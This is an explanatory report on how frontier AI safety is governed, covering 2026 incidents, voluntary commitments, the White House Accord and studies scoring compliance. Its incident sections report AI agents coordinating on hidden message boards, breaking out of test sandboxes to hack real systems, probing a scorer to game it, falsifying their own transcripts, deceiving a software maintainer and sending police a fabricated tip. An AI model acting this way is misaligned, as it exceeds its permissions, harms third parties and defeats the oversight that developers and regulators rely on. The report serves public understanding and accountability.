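# How AI companies, governments and civil society share the work of governing frontier AI safety

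## Why do companies and civil society help govern AI safety at all?

Governing frontier AI safety means finding out how dangerous the most capable AI systems are and deciding what their makers and users may do with them. In aviation and medicine, manufacturers run many of the tests, but a public authority can ground the aircraft or refuse the drug. In AI, a handful of companies do much of this work themselves. Governments do some of it with the companies' help, and a few civil society organisations (bodies that are neither state nor business, such as advocacy groups, research non-profits, unions and professional associations) check some of the results.

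*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Because the most advanced systems keep improving, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Its definition also includes AI agents built on such models, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

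A model evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it tends to do when left to itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common format for testing hacking skill, the capture-the-flag exercise. The evaluators invent a scenario, hide secret information (the "flag") on another machine and tell the model to break in and fetch it. To measure the model's underlying ability, they often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product, which leaves the tested model less restrained than the one customers use.

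Developers use evaluation results to apply their safety frameworks, which are documents they write to set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, these frameworks require certain safeguards to be in place before the company goes further.

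### The tasks

Governing frontier AI safety involves six public tasks: setting standards, testing models against them, monitoring models in training and in use, reporting incidents, restricting access to models too dangerous for general release, and imposing sanctions on those who break the rules. Frontier developers already do the first five in some form. Sanctions are harder to impose privately because fines and bans require state backing. A company can halt its own training, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, but it can also resume when it likes.

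### Why states lean on developers

Expertise is the most familiar reason. Schuett and colleagues base their proposals on the assumptions that regulators have limited expertise and information, that many safety practices are still young, and that developers are best placed to improve them. A detailed testing protocol that an official wrote today might be obsolete. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so the people who know most about how strict safety standards should be may also profit from lax ones. A regulator who learns the subject from developers can come to share their view without being bribed. The result is called capture, the steering of a public body or rule toward the interests of the firms it is meant to govern.

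Companies also control access to their models. They train models months before release, and never release some of them. Nobody outside can test these models without the owner's permission, which comes with terms. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety controls (an evaluator that checks against a stated standard is an auditor). For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared sensitive internal data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publication would have shown competitors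 how to go faster. That is a serious argument if speed is itself the danger, but the public has no way to verify it. Developers may also use less control than the terms allow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic could have vetoed their review and that it redacted nothing.

Companies also help govern AI safety because they can act faster than governments. According to ETV Bharat, METR's assessment found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Legislatures work much more slowly, and some decisions must be made too quickly even for an agency. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August 2026, staff who receive a severe alert about a model have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.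 Only someone inside the company can do that. The drawback is that officials tend to hear about a dangerous event after the company has decided how to handle it.

The last reason is that the law has gaps. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. They warn against reading the sample as a ranking or as evidence about other countries. In the United States, according to ETV Bharat, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Where no rule requires disclosure, companies choose what to publish and when.

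Civil society helps govern AI safety because a company's account of its own accident is hard to take on trust, and a government may lack the people or the access to check it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026 that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A non-profit can supply some of those facts, but it has no legal right to enter a laboratory to collect them, so it depends on developers for access much as a state does.

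### What happened in the summer of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents had been involved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. OpenAI ran agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and let them install software through a shared internal service named Artifactory. Agents in training found that they could use Artifactory to leave notes for one another and reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory failure in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

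The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them kept trying. On 10 July one found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and over the next two days agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring did not catch unusual activity until 19 July, the day agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

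OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI names cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary driver, whereas METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. The two accounts overlap a good deal, since OpenAI also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer, but METR's emphasis is more worrying for anyone who relies on evaluations. The agents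 also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own network, and how the company handled the matter. Fortune (2026) asked why the investigators had so little time and no access to the model mainly responsible. METR itself called the exercise an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

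The news led others to check their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, a testing contractor, had left the connection open. In one case a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic considers these closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, though it concedes that one older model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic (2026) later described a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Less serious cases kept turning up. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed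 that a model had sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved killing, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the British state, had the same kind of trouble. Developers let AISI switch off their cyber filters for testing. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs in late July, 10 of which included unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and it admits that it didn't revisit that choice fast enough as models improved. OpenAI (2026) added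 that one of its models had also attacked a real website during a test at Irregular.

So having public bodies run the tests would not, by itself, have prevented this. Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from the organisations that ran the tests. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about another case, in which its agents used the wiki as a message board. OpenAI defended itself in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, saying that it had treated the case as misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) rather than as a security breach, and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The second point seems fair, but a company can disclose a case without such a standard. The Decoder reports that METR wants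 developers to log incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation.

### From self-regulation to statute

Existing and proposed arrangements can be ranked roughly by legal force. The weakest is self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes, monitors and enforces its own rules. Safety frameworks began this way. A voluntary commitment, the next step up, is a public promise to a government or the public that no law requires and that carries no penalty of its own. One example is the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. A public-private partnership goes beyond a promise to a standing arrangement in which a public body and private organisations share a task, its costs or its decisions, as AISI and the developers do when they test models.

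In co-regulation, private bodies still write or check rules, but under powers and supervision set by law. Schuett and colleagues recommend something like this. A legislature would first require developers to follow broad principles, for example that frontier systems be safe and secure, and let them work out how. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee their work. More specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for dangerous-capability tests, would be added as knowledge grew. Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. The plan's weakness is that it needs people in government who can tell good safety practices from poor ones, so Schuett and colleagues call for urgently building up regulatory capacity.

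Laws are the strongest form of AI safety governance. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The governance triangle classifies schemes by who takes part in running them, which their legal force does little to show. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal devised it in 2009, originally to sort schemes for regulating business conduct across borders. The state, the firm and civil society each have a corner, and a scheme lies nearer to whichever has the larger share in running it. The triangle has seven regions, which cover schemes run by one kind of actor, by any two, or by all three. Abbott and Snidal argued that good regulation needs independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity, and that no single kind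 of actor usually has all of them.

| Region | An AI example | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| State | EU AI Act | Legislators set duties and public authorities enforce them |
| Firm | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic writes, applies and revises its own rules |
| Civil society | METR's proposal on incident logs | A non-profit proposes a practice that binds nobody |
| State and firm | AISI's cyber tests | Developers supply models with filters off; AISI tests them |
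| Firm and civil society | The inquiry at OpenAI | OpenAI sets scope and access; METR and Redwood investigate |
| State and civil society | Planned review of AISI's incident | AISI intends to have METR examine its own failure |
| All three | World Internet Conference's AI safety programme | State bodies, companies and non-profits contribute to a shared report |

The last of these is a multi-stakeholder forum, a body or process that gives states, companies and civil society each a recognised role in discussion or decision-making, though this one gives them a role only in discussion.

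### Legitimacy and accountability

A decision-maker is accountable when it must explain itself to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. After the July breach, OpenAI explained itself at length and METR judged part of what had happened, but METR had no power to impose consequences. A body is legitimate when the people affected by its decisions have good reason to accept its right to make them. It can lack legitimacy even when it promptly admits what went wrong. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later, but the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive had had no say in whether AISI should test such a model on the open internet.

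## What have developers promised governments?

Frontier developers have made three main sets of safety promises to governments: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The British and South Korean governments announced the 2024 commitments at a summit in Seoul. All three sets are voluntary. Their exact wording matters because no court or regulator is responsible for deciding what a vague phrase means, and a company can usually interpret its own promise in the way that suits it.

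### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden's administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies made eight promises:

1. to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out how it fails;
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and with one another;
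3. to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or other ways of showing users that a sound or image came from an AI;
6. to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses;
7. to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
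8. to build frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges.

Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. In the sixth, companies promised to publish a report covering their safety tests with each significant new model, and anyone can see whether such a report exists. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information, and the eighth promise describes what the companies already hoped to sell. On red-teaming, the companies listed topics to cover, including biological and chemical risks, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself, but did not specify how long testers would get or what results would delay a release.

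The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover the models people were using then. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The Biden administration intended the promises as an interim measure. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said that they were preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulation covered largely the same issues. The eight companies that joined in September 2023 were Adobe, Cohere,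 IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*.

The executive order came in October 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress passed no general law on frontier models. After Trump's election, a reporter for FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* had asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their pledges. Only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they backed out. But once the Biden administration had left office, it was unclear who was supposed to ask companies about their pledges.

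### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. The list was more international than the American one. It included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, as well as most of the large American developers. The signatories reaffirmed the eight practices of 2023 in nearly the same words. They added a promise that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

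They also agreed on what a framework should contain. A company would assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them. It would describe the safeguards meant to keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

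That is the strongest promise in the three texts, and the only one that could oblige a company to give up a product. But its strength depends on the company, which sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached one and whether its safeguards are good enough. Home governments may advise on thresholds "as appropriate". Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly. This seems sensible in a young field, but it also lets a company raise a threshold it is about to cross, without breaking its promise.

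The transparency promises leave companies similar discretion. Companies agreed to publish information about how they carry out their frameworks, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so.

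The next large summit after Paris, held in New Delhi in February 2026, did little to tighten these commitments. According to MeriTalk, the United States signed a non-binding declaration there alongside China, Russia, Iran, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Secure and trusted AI was one of the declaration's seven themes, which also included economic growth, science and skills. Companies made separate pledges about sharing aggregate data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but these added nothing to the Seoul promises on dangerous capabilities.

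### The White House Accord of 2026

The Accord came out of a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, two months after the first disclosures about AI agents breaking into real systems. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The term usually means AI far beyond human ability.

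The text fills a single page, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agrees to four layers of checks:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
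- **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside organisation assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

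The Hugging Face attack in July took place during tests on which OpenAI had failed to run its reasoning monitors. Under the Accord, the checking team ought to notice such a gap. If it didn't, the auditor might, and the board committee could demand to know why the gap was still open. The signatories mention training and deployment but not testing, though their separate promise to stop models from hacking would presumably cover such an attack.

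Every report promised in the Accord goes only as far as the company's board, so neither the public nor the government has a promised right to see one. The signatories set no danger thresholds, did not promise to delay or cancel anything, and did not say who qualifies as an auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will instead meet regularly to work out standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to slow AI down.

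Several large companies are missing from the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". AP reported that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what it contains. It quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. His colleague Shri Narayanan saw the Accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Both views are compatible with the text, since it would be useful for every company to adopt the practices of the most careful one, but the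 Accord gives no one a way to check whether they have. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time. Biden's officials had pushed for legislation much more firmly and still failed to get it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. It soon gained at least a supervisory role. The Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was to run a working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

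Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has three vice-chairs. Andrew Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition. Emil Michael is the defence under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor directs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Politico obtained the charter, and its report, as relayed in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, adds officials from the National Security Agency and the health department. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and venture capitalist David Sacks advise the Force. It plans to consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates, but none are reported to have a seat.

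The Force is due to last 120 days, until about 12 February 2027 if the period began with the first meeting. Trump's chief of staff can extend this period or hand the Force's work to another agency. The Force must give the president a report on the risks of AI. Under the charter, the report will also cover standards for advanced models and the possible costs of overregulation. At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission an assessment from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, members discussed no new laws or rules but agreed to develop a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

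This reporting system could matter more than the Accord. In 2023 developers promised to work toward sharing information, and at Seoul they promised to give trusted bodies more detail where appropriate, but none of the three texts commits them to telling a government about a particular accident by a particular time. Clayton wants something firmer. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he explains why the Force is considering mandatory reporting by citing a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August.

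Officials have sometimes spoken as if the duty already existed. In a statement to Axios, the Force described reporting and fixing incidents as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Anadolu summary of the Axios story, adds that there is no explanation of how anyone will monitor compliance or what sanctions a company might face for not reporting. A workable duty also needs a definition of an incident and a time limit. Written rules like these would have weakened OpenAI's excuse for keeping quiet about the German wiki.

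Kupor has pointed to existing criminal and civil law, and bodies such as the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as means of enforcement. He also said the Force would audit how companies carry out the Accord. Legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* caution that legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

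### The December milestones

On 3 December 2026, members of the Force met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines that the Accord had lacked. According to the White House's account, quoted in CNA (2026), each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the independent board committee would meet to review compliance with the Accord. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, due by the end of December.

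The White House says the companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to having minimum standards, but only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The News International describes these as firm deadlines, yet a company whose committee first met in March could fairly say that it had aimed for January. The dates are still an improvement on September, because a journalist can now call each company on 1 January and ask whether it has an auditor. On 4 December neither deadline had arrived, so it was too early to judge compliance.

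### How the three texts compare

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 later, from several continents | 6 American companies and the president |
| Precision | Eight broad promises, some with detailed topics | Required contents for a safety framework, but each company picks its own thresholds | Four layers of checks, with no thresholds |
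| Deadline | None | Framework due by the Paris summit in February 2025 | None at signing; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
| Evidence required | A public report with each significant new model | A public framework and information on how the company applies it, with exceptions | Reports to the board; an announced process for internal controls |
| Verifier | None named, though outside experts help with red-teaming | None named | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
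| Sanction | None | None | None |

At Seoul, companies focused on when a model would be too dangerous to release. The later Accord dealt mainly with who would check their controls and dropped any mention of a point at which they would stop, so the promises did not become stricter in every respect. All six signatories of the Accord had also joined the Seoul commitments, and they presented the four layers as an addition to other precautions, so in principle both sets of promises apply to them. Combining the two would let an auditor check whether a company had respected its own thresholds, but the Accord does not require companies to ask for that check.

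### What hiring an auditor would prove

If a developer announces on 30 December 2026 that it has hired an external auditor, an outsider can check the date, the auditor's name and experience, and whether the auditor is a separate organisation. If the auditor confirms the appointment, there is little doubt that the company has met the milestone. But the company could also hire an auditor without announcing it, since the White House's account requires an announcement about the process for internal controls, not about the auditor.

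The scope of the work is much less clear. In September the companies promised an assessment of whether their controls work as intended. The December wording is that the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could mean much more or the same thing. One company might ask its auditor to confirm that monitoring software is running on its public chatbot. Another might have its auditor attack the monitors used on unreleased agents to see whether they raise an alarm. Both would have hired an auditor by 31 December, but only the second would learn much about the kind of failure that occurred in July.

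The order of the deadlines makes this worse, because the companies have until the end of January to adopt minimum standards, a month after they are due to hire the auditor. The auditor may have nothing to audit against for the first few weeks, and may then be working from standards that the company wrote for itself. Crowell & Moring notes that California has just passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, which might help determine who is qualified, but the Accord does not depend on that process.

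The contract also determines what access an auditor gets. The milestone would be met whether the auditor received full transcripts and time with staff or a slide presentation and a list of approved questions. The access given in the summer inquiry at OpenAI fell somewhere between the two and would also meet the milestone.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company can keep the findings, the scope of the work and the auditor's objections private. A short public statement of what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show and what remained unfixed would let outsiders tell a serious audit from a token one without revealing much commercially sensitive information.

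The auditor also has no power to stop a release. It can tell the committee that a control has failed, and the committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes it, but no one has promised to delay the release until then. A company could launch on schedule after its directors received an unfavourable audit and still meet all its December commitments.

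## Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

Companies keep some voluntary commitments and break others, and outsiders often cannot tell which. The Accord of September 2026 is too recent to have much of a record, so most of the evidence concerns commitments made in 2023 and 2024.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on what each had made public by 31 December 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Three indicators, for example, cover the promise to protect model weights: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

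A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%), which they call substantial agreement. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so the scoring still depended a lot on judgement. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each.

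The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models.

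The average slightly overstates compliance. Half the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking because the commitment didn't apply to them. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Leaving out these 32 judgements would lower the average to about 50%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Their average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. With 16 companies scored on three indicators each, those averages equal 8 and 11 points out of 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each. Palantir accounts for the difference. The text lists it among the eleven companies with no points, but the tables of scores give it all three. Weight security ranks last on either figure, and the overall average still rounds to 53%. But with only 48 points available, one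 company can change the weight security average by six percentage points.

### What a score of zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. Adobe, for instance, red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks it tested for. The strongest case for secrecy is in protecting model weights, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. A company with excellent but secret protection would score the same as one with none. Apart from the promise of public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of compliance.

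Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems but reply that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators using public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal a model. That seems right, and it supports more disclosure, but it doesn't make the scores of zero better evidence of broken promises.

The scoring can also be too generous. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House text never defined what protecting children would involve, so the researchers credited constructive steps even when other conduct worked against that goal.

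Some companies interpret their promises differently from the researchers, and not unreasonably. Meta said that publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations fulfilled its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

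### Did signing make a difference?

The six highest scorers were the six companies then belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten signatories. The gap may reflect wealth rather than any effect of membership, since the members include some of the richest technology companies in the world, which can afford to test models thoroughly and write long reports about them. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. Two of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies, and the researchers awarded those points largely for Forum membership. That could explain up to 7 of the 34 percentage points.

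The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may mean that a company promised what it was already doing.

To tell whether the promises changed behaviour, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed and what similar companies did without signing. The study makes neither comparison, but it can still identify companies that failed to provide evidence, which can help journalists and officials decide what to ask them.

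### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Nine months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then, including all three Chinese signatories, still had no published framework.

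Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name twelve companies that published a framework and six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, are on neither list. If they also published none, eight frameworks are missing.

The companies had also promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 companies that made this promise are on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere is on neither. The six companies' conditions could still be vague.

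Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would have the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

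These figures are not comparable with those for the White House commitments. OpenAI's score of 83% in one study and 33% in the other mostly reflects two different questions. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had taken some documented step that fitted its promise, while Stelling and colleagues asked how closely a document matched an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice. A fairer target may be 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. That is three times the median, and somebody in the industry has already found each of those provisions acceptable. (SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, as the study discloses.)

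A framework can also score well without the company following it. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. A count of published frameworks would still include xAI among the companies that kept their commitments.

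### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each expert graded the areas they knew and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

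| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Published |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Published |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Published |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Published |
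| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Signed, not published |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one line of the index still lists it as a C+. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert since the winter edition. The general verdict has changed less than the grades. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that the winter edition had found major companies "far short of emerging global standards".

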